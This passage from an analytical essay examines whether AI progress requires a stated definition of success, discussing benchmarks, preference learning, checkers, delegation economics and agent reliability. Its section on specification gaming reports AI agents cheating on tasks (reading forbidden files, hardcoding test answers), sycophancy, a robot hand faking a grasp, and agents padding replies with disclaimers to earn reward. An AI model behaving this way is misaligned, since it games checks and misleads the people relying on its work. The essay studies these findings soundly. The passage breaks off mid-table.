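The two clear cases were ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's puzzles, and τ²-bench, in which a model has to cooperate with customers who need support. GPT-4's 2023 test suite still included several benchmarks that went no higher than the first tier.

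Some of this result comes from the way Mineault and colleagues set up the survey. They borrowed the tiers from an earlier scheme that ranks mental functions by how far AI has got with them. Its third tier consists by definition of functions that AI researchers have rarely explored, so it would be surprising to find many benchmarks there. They also had GPT-5.2 do the sorting. They ran it 50 times to see whether the labels were stable, but this would not reveal a mistake that the model made in every run.

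Still, the survey shows where the published effort went. Mineault and colleagues think these suites steer commercial models more directly than any other tests, because the laboratories optimise against them.

### Do scores lead progress or follow it?

If this account is right, AI should improve slowly at anything without a score. Mollick's joyless poetry course fits this prediction fairly well, since Fable could check the course's facts but had no way to measure fun.

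One of Mineault and colleagues' own examples fits their argument badly. They asked three leading models to build a web page for practising three chess positions where the player can checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board, but most often filled it with invalid positions. One model did not change its approach even after repeated feedback. It had already loaded ordinary chess software that can check a position instantly, so it had a way to score the result but did not use it.

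Everyday writing is a problem for the account, much as conversation was for Lipton's. Models write good letters of complaint to landlords, though there is no well-known leaderboard for them. The account could explain this only if a skill also improves when something related to it, such as predicting text, has a score, and that claim is much harder to test.

Without scores, it is also hard to tell whether progress has been slow. Researchers can plot how quickly programs improved at recognising photographs, but they mostly have to rely on impressions for tact or good judgement. A person who has just seen a chatbot say something tactless may underrate how much it has improved.

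The prediction that a clear score will bring progress can be checked against the ARC benchmark, which has had one since 2019. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said that OpenAI's GPT models had risen only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 87.5% at an expensive setting. The score had been equally clear throughout those four years, so something else must have caused the jump.

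AI solved the third version, ARC-AGI-3, much faster. It consists of small games without instructions, and the player must work out both the rules and the goal. Every leading model scored below 1% at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *Results*, the benchmark's public scoreboard, lists OpenAI's best model at 7.78% in July 2026, 99.95% in early September and 100% in November.

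The September model, GPT-6 Astra, got its near-perfect score when it could keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. In that set-up, it also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. Its best score on the simpler interface that every model can use was 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These results are impressive evidence that a model can work out a goal it hasn't been told. But the designers gave each game a definite goal, and ARC Prize says the games lack the open-endedness of the real world. The results are therefore relevant to requirements that somebody could have stated, and much less relevant to aims that people disagree about.

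Perhaps benchmarks mostly follow AI's abilities. Their designers want tasks that are hard but achievable. Shannon chose chess partly for that reason, and DARPA divided its problems into pieces that looked attainable. GLUE's makers discarded tasks that were already too easy, and ARC Prize says its tests have to advance as AI does. If everyone sets tests near the limit of what machines can do, the tests will cluster where progress is happening, even if they do nothing to cause it. The survey of laboratory suites largely fits this pattern, because first-tier tests disappeared once models could reliably pass them.

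Timing helps separate the two explanations. Chess had a score from the beginning, but machines didn't beat the world champion until 1997. DARPA backed speech recognition for its military and commercial uses when it looked like a risky investment. In both cases, people chose the task before machines were good at it.

Hidden Markov models won the speech contests, but they had existed since the 1960s. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entry, recalls that computers had previously been too weak and digital recordings too scarce to train them properly. If DARPA had held the same contest in 1970, the hand-written rules might well have won.

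## The reply that success can be learned or checked without being written down

The speech researchers of the 1980s at least agreed on a score, whereas the developers of today's language models never had one for most of what their models do. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic defined a good letter of complaint, a clear explanation of a blood test or a tactful reply declining a wedding invitation, yet the models write all of these well. If developers could build only what they can specify, they could not have built general-purpose models.

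This reply weakens the claim more than anything in the historical record does, because it applies to nearly everything a general model can do. Training still needs a number to maximise, but developers have found four ways to get one without saying what success in the task is. They can score a model on how well it predicts text, how often people prefer its output to an alternative, whether its output passes an automatic check, or what marks a judge gives it.

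### Predicting the next word

A language model starts out as a program that guesses how a text continues, one word or piece of a word at a time. At each position *t* it gives every possible next word a probability. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the word that really came next. If the model gave that word a 50% chance, the loss goes up by 0.69. If it gave the word a 1% chance, the loss goes up by 4.6.

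The formula contains nothing about toy boxes. But suppose a story has Little John find his toy box in the pen and then climb over the "rail" or "side", and a model has to predict that last word. If the model interprets "pen" as a writing tool, it will give the word too little probability, and training will push it towards the playpen meaning. Through many such corrections, models picked up the knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought nobody could supply.

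The people who wrote a model's training text followed standards without stating them. Thousands of letters to landlords, for example, show what tenants thought would work. But the model learns what people typically write, whether or not it is any good. If it has had no other training, it may continue a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common.

### Learning from comparisons

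*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes how Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. A formula for a good backflip would have to reward height, rotation and landing in the right proportions. Instead of writing one, they had a person watch pairs of short clips and pick whichever looked more like a backflip. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, were enough.

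A second program, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score *r* that fitted those choices. It assumed that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training sets the scores to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible. The robot then practises to earn higher scores, and the person supplies more comparisons as it improves.

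Developers use the same formula for language models, with pairs of replies in place of clips. They then train the model to maximise the average of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the model now gives to reply *y*, π₀(y) is the probability it gave before this stage, and β sets how strongly the second term counts. That term keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, because the reward model is a poor guide to replies unlike any that people compared.

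With enough comparisons, the lead of A over B learned under this formula settles at log(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the share of people who chose A. In the penicillin case, four of MYCIN's eight judges wanted a second drug and four did not, so the lead would be log 1, or zero, and the model would treat the two prescriptions as equally good. If six of the eight had preferred the same prescription, its lead would be about 1.1. Training can therefore proceed even when people disagree about what is good, although the objective reading might suggest otherwise. The model learns an average of people's preferences, which may not be what a particular patient needs.

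The scores are also limited by what people notice. In another of the 2017 experiments, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping. According to research reviewed in *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), language models learned to agree with their users, partly because people preferred agreeable answers.

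The BASALT contest, first held in 2021, tried this approach on tasks in the video game Minecraft that had no reward function. Entrants had to build agents that could find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen up animals beside a village, or build a house in the village's style. The organisers described each task in a sentence or two, supplied recordings of people doing it, and had people judge the results by comparing videos. The judging worked well enough to rank the entries, although nobody had defined "scenic". The problem was the agents' skill. They were mostly far worse than human players, and the team that won in 2021 had combined learned parts with a hand-written plan of the steps.

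### Automatic checkers and marking schemes

Where a program can check an answer, developers don't need people to compare anything. The reward *R* is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets a score relative to the others:

advantage = (R − mean of R) / standard deviation of R.

Suppose two attempts out of eight pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to do what it did in the successful attempts. If all eight fail, no attempt is better than the mean, so the model learns nothing. Even a perfect checker is therefore useless until the model succeeds occasionally, just as McCarthy's test for a solution was useless to a machine that would take too long to find one. Learning to predict text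 first makes the model succeed often enough to learn from the checker.

Phan and colleagues credit systems trained by reinforcement learning with resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow.

Most work has no such checker, and for that developers can use a judge, often another model, with a list of criteria. If the judge marks criterion *k* as met (sₖ = 1) or not (sₖ = 0), and the criterion has weight wₖ, the reward is

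R = Σₖ wₖsₖ / Σₖ wₖ.

The hotel chain might give a weight of 1 to apologising, 3 to keeping any refund within the limit, and 2 to not blaming the receptionist without evidence. A reply that meets only the first two gets 4/6, or 0.67.

A marking scheme is a partial specification, so relying on one concedes much of the claim. The judge fills in what "apologising" means, but somebody had to think of the receptionist. The judges also tend to overrate freelance work, among other faults. Phan and colleagues also mention a training run that Anthropic rolled back after its agents learned, among other things, to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers.

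### Ease of checking as a forecast

Wei and Karpathy both use ease of checking to forecast what AI will learn to do. Wei argues that a network learns faster when checks are fast and accurate, because it can take many training steps and learn a lot from each one. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that eleven hexagons of side one will fit inside. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, tests them and improves on the best, can work on this even if nobody knows the answer or a good way to search for it. A program only has to check that the small hexagons don't overlap and measure the big one.

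Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and most of those were easy to verify. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would be unlikely to become popular. If so, there are few of them to compare with, and the record can't show that AI does worse on them. A better test would compare tasks that are equally difficult for people but differ in how easy they are to check.

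People can also make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. Wei's example is coding problems, where reading someone's program is tedious but a good set of tests checks it at once. Whoever writes the tests, however, has to decide what the program should do in each case, which is most of what writing a specification involves.

Karpathy accepts that AI can have abilities that nobody can check automatically. These have to come from imitation, which he calls a weaker method, or from "neural net magic of generalization", where a model trained on some tasks turns out to be good at others. This exception is large because it includes writing tactful letters and most conversation. His argument seems to explain where AI becomes superhuman better than where it becomes useful.

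### When is it worth handing over the work?

Wei and Karpathy are mainly concerned with checks during training, but an employer needs to check results while the system is in use. A task can allow one kind of check without the other. Developers could train a model on old tax returns whose correct figures they know, but nobody has the answers to this year's return. Conversely, no program can grade a chat reply in training, though its reader can judge it in seconds.

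Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put the checking of finished work at the centre of a theory of delegation. For a task *i* to be worth handing over safely, it has to meet two conditions:

c_A(i) < w and c_H(i) < B.

Here c_A is the cost of having a machine do the task, *w* is the wage of a person who could do it instead, c_H is the cost of having a person verify the result, and *B* is the most the firm would pay for that verification. The two conditions divide work into four zones.

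| | Firm can afford to verify | Firm cannot afford to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Machine is dearer than a person | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Neither condition requires a specification. A hotel manager who can't define a good reply can still recognise and approve one. Catalini and colleagues similarly say that a person may recognise good work but be unable to write its quality into a contract. They add that judging one agent's work is very different from judging a hundred agents' work at once. In the hotel, for example, a manager who can approve fifty replies a day can't approve five thousand.

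They calculate the cost of verification as

c_H = w × t / S,

where *t* is how long it takes for the quality of the result to become clear and *S* is the checker's experience. To take invented figures, a checker with S = 1 who earns $50 an hour costs $5 for a result that proves itself in six minutes. If the truth takes 2,000 hours to come out, the cost is $100,000. An expert with twice the experience halves the effective wait, but if the expert charges $150 an hour the bill rises to $150,000.

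The formula counts the wait for feedback as part of the cost of a check, which is strange because nobody pays a reviewer to spend a year waiting. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that somebody remains responsible for the error until it comes to light. The dollar figures deserve little weight, but the ranking of tasks is sensible. The formula makes a snippet of code much cheaper to check than an investment decision, and it fits the insurance-approval agent, whose feedback arrives late.

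The theory also fits the order in which AI products became popular. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely used ones produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. The same logic seems to explain why many agents stop after a few steps for a person to look at their work.

The theory is an incomplete explanation of narrow deployment, though. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms into the runaway risk zone, because the machine is cheap and someone else often bears the damage. So the second condition identifies when delegation is safe, but doesn't explain why some firms respect it and others, such as the builders of recommendation feeds, don't. The paper is also purely theoretical and doesn't estimate how much work falls in each zone.

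One of its predictions suggests that confined roles may not last. Checking produces corrections, reviews and audit logs that firms can use as training data. Each time the hotel manager rewrites a draft, the chain gets two replies and the manager's choice between them, which is the data preference learning needs. After a year, the chain may have trained the system to do the work it had reserved for the manager. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse", since the experts produce the data used to replace them.

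### Someone still has to say what is new

Even free and perfect checking would leave people with work to do, according to Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*. Liang treats a task as a series of *E* small decisions. In a fraction ν of them, the agent can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to say. Total human effort is then

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E,

where c_v, c_c and c_d are the costs per decision of verifying results, correcting errors and dividing up the work. Better checkers reduce c_v and c_c, but they don't touch ν. If a website involves 1,000 decisions and a tenth are new, its owner has to settle 100 questions. A site twice the size brings 200.

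Liang admits that the straight-line growth is "essentially bookkeeping", because it follows from assuming a fixed share of new decisions. The size of that share matters more in practice. In one of Liang's simulations, human effort was 1.05 units per decision when the agent could infer nothing about the person's wishes, and 0.06 when it could infer 99% of them. Effort still doubled when the task doubled in size, but a seventeenfold reduction would be very valuable to an employer. Most of the remaining 0.06 was checking.

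The stronger part of the argument concerns preferences people don't know they have. Liang imagines telling an agent to take $10,000 and build an app that brings in $100,000 a year. That goal leaves open whether the owner would accept an app that is legally dubious or one that collapses after six months. Mollick likewise began to worry about the customers of Fable's business only when it was nearly ready to run, and a checker that counted only dollars would have passed it.

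Liang overstates one step by arguing that being able to recognise a right answer does not help find one. It helps enormously when a machine can make a million quick attempts, as the hexagon problem shows. Liang accepts elsewhere that human effort need not grow with the task at all when the goal is fully stated and a machine can check whether it has been met. The counter-reply is therefore strongest at an earlier stage, when somebody has to decide what the checker should test. Old tests or past examples may already settle this for a familiar kind of task, but somebody has to decide it for a new one.

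Learning from comparisons also requires a person to specify success. A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit of information, so the person who taught the robot its backflip supplied up to about 900 bits by choosing between clips. That is much easier than writing a formula and needs no expertise, but the person must still be able to recognize a backflip. Karpathy seems to have run into the same limit in his own work. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes him as saying that he is becoming a bottleneck in "just even knowing what are we trying to build".

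Liang considers learning on the job the most likely solution. If an agent learned from each answer, so that the chance of needing help at decision *t* fell as 1/t, it would need on average about 7.5 answers for a task of 1,000 decisions and about 8.2 for one of 2,000. A good assistant behaves roughly this way after a few months with the same boss. Liang wrote in March 2026 that no current system could learn this way within a task.

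### Passing the check without doing the job

The more serious problem with using a check instead of a specification is specification gaming, in which a system can learn to pass the check without doing the intended task. Two studies from 2026 measure this in current agents.

Phan and colleagues gave nine agents hard tasks in ten categories and made it possible to cheat on them. In one task, the agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but the image's hidden data points to a file with the coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating only if it reads the file, not if it just notices the clue. The overall score is the average across all ten categories.

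| Agent | Proving a conjecture | Work for clients | Board games | Fixing software | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 100% | 2% | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 55% | 25% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95% | 100% | 82% | 0% | 72% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 55% | 100% | 15% | 78% |

These rates are startling, but they measure behaviour under temptation, not in ordinary work. One of the ten categories instead measures how far a model shifts its forecasts towards the user's opinion.

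Most of the assignments didn't forbid the shortcut, so the agent had to understand that someone who asks it to demonstrate its ability wants its own work. This rule was unwritten, like the rule against McCarthy's winged horse, but some agents evidently knew it. Claude Opus 5, asked to design a protein, reasoned that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next action. Writing down the missing requirement is not always enough either. Telling agents not to cheat often helped a lot but didn't reliably stop them, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after a reminder to do its own work.

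Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied 30 large programming tasks, from a simple data reader to an operating system kernel. Each came with a written specification and a set of tests that the agent could run. These tests covered features one at a time. A hidden set used the same features in combination, as the specification said real users would. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden one would do both in a single query. The measure of gaming is the gap

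Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap grew by about 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent that was asked for a compiler produced 2,900 lines that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

The look-up table is plainly gaming. Many of the other failures may not be, because an agent that honestly tried and failed to make its features work together would show the same gap. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The two studies seem to disagree about whether progress helps. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models, while Phan and colleagues report that earlier models cheated less, even when they had found the opportunity. This is probably because stronger models are better at building working software, which shrinks the gap in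 *SpecBench* however willing they are to cheat.

*SpecBench* is awkward for the claim about unspecified success because its agents had a specification. Human-readable instructions said that users would combine the features, but agents still built for the tests. The tests were less complete than the specification, which supports the reading that the problem lies in checking. This also limits the reply that success can be learned, because an automatic score can replace a written standard only to the extent that the score is hard to game.

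### Do the trainable jobs match the deployed ones?

If checking and practice decide what AI can do, we should be able to predict which jobs it will learn. Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, tried to predict this for the whole US economy. They had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rate how suitable each of 17,951 tasks from the government's database of occupations was for reinforcement learning. It returned valid scores for 17,893.

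A task that needs a body, such as washing dishes, gets zero. This ruled out 43.9% of the scored tasks. The model rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how far a program could verify the result, how cheaply developers could simulate the setting, and how soon feedback arrives. The index rescales the average rating S̄ to run from 0 to 100:

index = (S̄ − 1) / 9 × 100.

Data entry keyers score highest at 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Among broad groups, computing and mathematical occupations score highest at 56 and construction lowest at 8. For tasks that don't need a body, verification averaged only 5.2 out of 10, the lowest of the eight features except for task variability, which covers how much the work differs from case to case.

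Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave the comparison with actual adoption to future work, but a rough comparison shows some agreement. Coding agents are among the most developed products, and computing scores highest on the index. Insurance claims clerks score 70, and Pan and colleagues found agents working on insurance claims. Credit authorisers score 71, and banks have long used software to approve payments, though mostly an older kind that the index doesn't cover.

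Other cases fit the index badly. Nuclear reactor operators and air traffic controllers score high because their instruments give quick and definite feedback, but letting a language model do either job alone would be alarming. Taxi driving presumably scores zero because it requires a body, yet Waymo's cars operate without a driver. The last mismatch arises because the index leaves out robots by design.

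The broad agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any index that gives zero to physical work will match the fact that people use language models mostly at desks. Across all occupations, Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index had a correlation of 0.91 with a well-known older index of how much time language models could save. Without the physical tasks, the correlation fell to 0.38. Usage data for desk work could therefore show which index predicts better, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of verification, because the eight features tend to rise and fall together.

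The scoring may also be circular. Two other models ranked the occupations almost identically, with correlations of about 0.97, but all three were presumably trained on a lot of text about which jobs AI is taking over. They might rate payroll as trainable partly because people often say it is.

Writers and editors are the most informative exception. When Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave out physical tasks, both occupations rank high for the time a language model could save and low for reinforcement learning, because good prose is hard to verify. Yet drafting and editing are among the most common uses of chatbots, and the person who asked for the draft checks it.

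## The rival explanation from reliability over many steps

Payroll clerks score near the top of Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index of trainable jobs, and the right pay for each employee is fairly easy to state. A company might still refuse to let an agent run payroll alone because the agent makes too many mistakes. On this explanation, success in most office work is clear enough, and AI stays in confined roles because small chances of error at each step add up over a long job.

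Suppose a job has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the job. Then

P(success) = pⁿ.

An agent that is 95% reliable at each step finishes eight steps correctly 66% of the time and 50 steps 8% of the time. To finish 50 steps correctly 90% of the time, it needs a per-step reliability of 0.9^(1/50) ≈ 99.8%, or about one mistake in 475 steps. This would explain why nearly half the systems in Pan and colleagues' survey ran for fewer than five steps before a person stepped in.

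The formula underestimates an agent's chance of finishing a task if the agent can correct its own mistakes. If it corrects a share *c* of them, its reliability per step rises from p to p + (1 − p)c. For example, correcting nine in ten mistakes raises an agent's reliability per step from 95% to 99.5%, and its chance of finishing 50 steps from 8% to 78%.

### Measuring a task by how long people take

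METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of its 170 tasks, and took the average time of those who succeeded as the length of each task. The shortest take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longest, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. AI agents then attempted each task several times, and METR fitted a curve to their results:

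P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and β is how steeply success falls with length. The agent's *50% time horizon*, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This length is measured in the time a person would take, not the time the agent takes, which is usually several times shorter.

METR's tasks are deliberately well specified, and a program can score all of them. An unclear goal therefore can't explain an agent's failure on one, which makes these failures the best evidence that unreliability is an obstacle in its own right. Kwa and colleagues read 63 failed runs. OpenAI's GPT-4 repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of its 31 failures. The later o1 did that in only 2 of its 32, but it gave up too early in 16.

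Horizons have grown from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. According to Mineault and colleagues, they grew 240-fold between GPT-4 (4 minutes) and Anthropic's Claude Mythos (16 hours). METR released a new set of tasks in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

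The recent figures are rough. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the previous set of tasks, so the Mythos figure was already at that limit. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Most of the human times in the new set are themselves estimates.

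The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Part of the 240-fold rise in horizons was also easier than its size suggests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, so a model's horizon could rise from 2 to 30 minutes with little improvement. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with task length.

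### Half-lives

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's early results looked like radioactive decay. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in the time a person would need. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. This explains why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't do two days' work by doing a day's work twice.

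Under this model, the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time is always 0.32 of its half-life. Mineault and colleagues used that ratio to check the model on newer systems. The ratio was close to 0.32 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but about 0.2 from GPT-4 to Mythos. For example, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.18. The ratio for people was 0.04.

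A ratio below 0.32 means that the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. An agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Ord came to accept this too. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate in February 2026 in favour of a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k).

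With *k* = 1 this is the half-life model, and with a smaller *k* the risk falls over time. Ord reports a *k* of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The agents' *k* hardly changed as models improved, and Mineault and colleagues likewise found that the ratio stayed the same while horizons grew 240-fold. Newer models make fewer mistakes at every stage of a task, but they don't seem to have become better at recovering from them.

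### A company that needs 99%

An agent that gets 99% of payslips right still pays ten people the wrong amount in a company of a thousand. The table converts a 16-hour horizon to this and other reliability standards. These figures are extrapolations, since nobody has measured a 99% horizon.

| Curve, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours | Longest task at 80% | At 90% | At 99% | Success on a 64-hour task |
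|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 14 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, ratio 0.2 | 3.2 hours | 66 minutes | 2 minutes | 16% |
| METR's curve, ratio 0.2 | 3.2 hours | 75 minutes | 5 minutes | 23% |
| Weibull, the human ratio of 0.04 | 38 minutes | 5 minutes | ⅓ of a second | 32% |

If the horizon is a 40-hour work week, the 14 minutes becomes 35 and the 2 minutes becomes 6. So an agent that succeeds at week-long jobs half the time might be trustworthy only for jobs of a few minutes, and many companies use agents in roughly this way.

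The last row shows why the 99% column shouldn't be taken too literally. It implies that a professional who can do two days' work half the time can't be trusted for more than a third of a second. That is absurd, so something must be wrong with extrapolating the curve that far. One possible cause, which Ord raised in 2025, is that the human results mix people of different abilities. Some of METR's professionals could do a given task and some couldn't, and the average success rate across both groups falls slowly with task length even if each person's risk of failure is constant.

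Mineault and colleagues treat the fall from 0.32 to 0.2 as progress towards the human pattern. The last column shows that it is progress for long tasks. But if the 50% horizon stays the same, a lower ratio is worse for a company that wants near-certainty on short tasks. Ord also makes this point, and adds that the available data aren't enough to distinguish the Weibull curve from METR's. When researchers fit both curves to all the results, rather than just to the ratio as in the table, the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as METR's. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

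If low reliability is all that confines agents, the confinement should loosen quickly, whichever curve is right. Under the constant rate, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so it trails by about six doublings. Ord put that delay at about four years when horizons doubled every seven months. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would be just under two years, or about two and a half years with the Weibull curve in the table.

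### Slips, or tasks the agent can't do

The half-life model suggests that an agent fails by chance and might succeed on another try. METR's results for GPT-5 only partly fit that. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the remaining third.

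Whether an agent fails at random or always fails on the same jobs matters a lot to an employer. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at any job, and a program can tell good results from bad ones. Seven attempts will then produce at least one success 99% of the time. But if the agent always fails on a third of the jobs, more attempts can't raise its success rate above 67%. A company whose job is in the third that the agent does reliably could let it work alone today, but the company would need a way of checking results to find that out.

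Reliability and checking are therefore hard to separate as explanations. If a company can check an agent's work easily and accurately, it can use an agent that fails half the time, as programmers do when they rerun a coding agent until the tests pass. Without a check, even rare failures are a problem because they are delivered undetected along with the good work.

### From test tasks to real work

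METR says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, which draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. OpenAI has estimated how often its coding agents complete its own staff's research tasks without human intervention. In October, they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

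If the constant-rate model applied here, doubling the length would have cut success from 46% to about 21%. Success fell only to 35%, so length mattered much less than the model predicts. The kind of work mattered more. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. Such code seems hard to write even though its aims are fairly clear, such as returning the right output quickly, so the specification claim can't easily explain the low figure.

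These horizons are far shorter than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that at 80% success, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Some of the gap may come from unstated requirements, since a researcher who interrupts an agent may be correcting a mistake or adding a requirement they forgot to state. OpenAI's completion figures would count both the same way.

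To measure the effect of messiness directly, Kwa and colleagues scored METR's longer tasks on 16 features of real work, such as limited resources and surroundings that change during the task. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones, particularly where they got no clear feedback or had to find information they hadn't been given. A model based only on length can't account for this difference, while both the conditions reading and the checking reading predict it. But agents improved on messy tasks about as fast as on clean ones.

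METR's November update includes a few tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI tests for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, Faisal reports progress on the design task, with Claude Opus 5.5 reaching "borderline above the bar" when every model was clearly below it a year earlier. In a design task like this, the models can finish the document but experienced people don't want to use it, which is a different kind of failure from making a mistake at step 30 of 50.

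### Illegal chess positions

Mineault and colleagues' chess app is a useful test because its failure could be of either kind. Models wrote working software around invalid positions. In one version, it is White's turn but Black is already in check, which can't happen in a real game because Black would have had to get out of check on the previous move.

Producing legal positions didn't require guessing at anyone's taste, because anyone who asks for chess positions means legal ones, and the rules of chess are thoroughly documented. Legality could still be an unstated requirement, like the rule against McCarthy's winged horse, since nobody had told the model that the positions must be legal.

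One way to tell the two explanations apart is to state the missing requirement and try again. If the brief was the problem, the next version should be fine. Mineault and colleagues provide less direct evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could get feedback and use tools as it worked, but it stuck with a bad strategy and didn't run its positions through the chess software. This suggests it failed to check its own work, though a fuller brief might also have helped.

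Mineault and colleagues say the agent lacked *metacognition*, the ability to monitor one's own work and change course when it goes badly. In their comparison, a novice programmer might struggle to make the pieces draggable but would check that the app let someone practise endgames. In the formula for repaired mistakes, the agent had a high *p* and a low *c*. The models were GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all about a year old, and they thought newer ones might well get this app right.

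Chess is a favourable case for self-checking, because exact rules and a program to apply them already exist. Plenty of other work has neither.

### Missing context and disagreement as sources of error

A theory by Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, brings the two explanations together by asking how reliable a perfect model could be. Each task has a prompt *X* and a wanted output *Y*. The *reliability ceiling* is

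R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is how uncertain the right output is before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X; Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. Suppose the hotel chain has eight equally likely ways to settle a complaint. Choosing one of eight takes three bits of information. If the guest's message rules out all but two, it has supplied two of the three bits, and the ceiling is 2/3. A larger model can't raise it, because the missing bit isn't in the prompt.

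Majumdar splits what is missing into two parts:

1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ.

The first part, δᵣ, is existing information that somebody could give the model. For example, the hotel's policy file may include whether guests get a refund for noise. The second, δᵤ, has no settled value, because people disagree about the right output or because it depends on taste. This gives three kinds of task.

| Kind of task | What the prompt leaves out | Majumdar's examples |
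|---|---|---|
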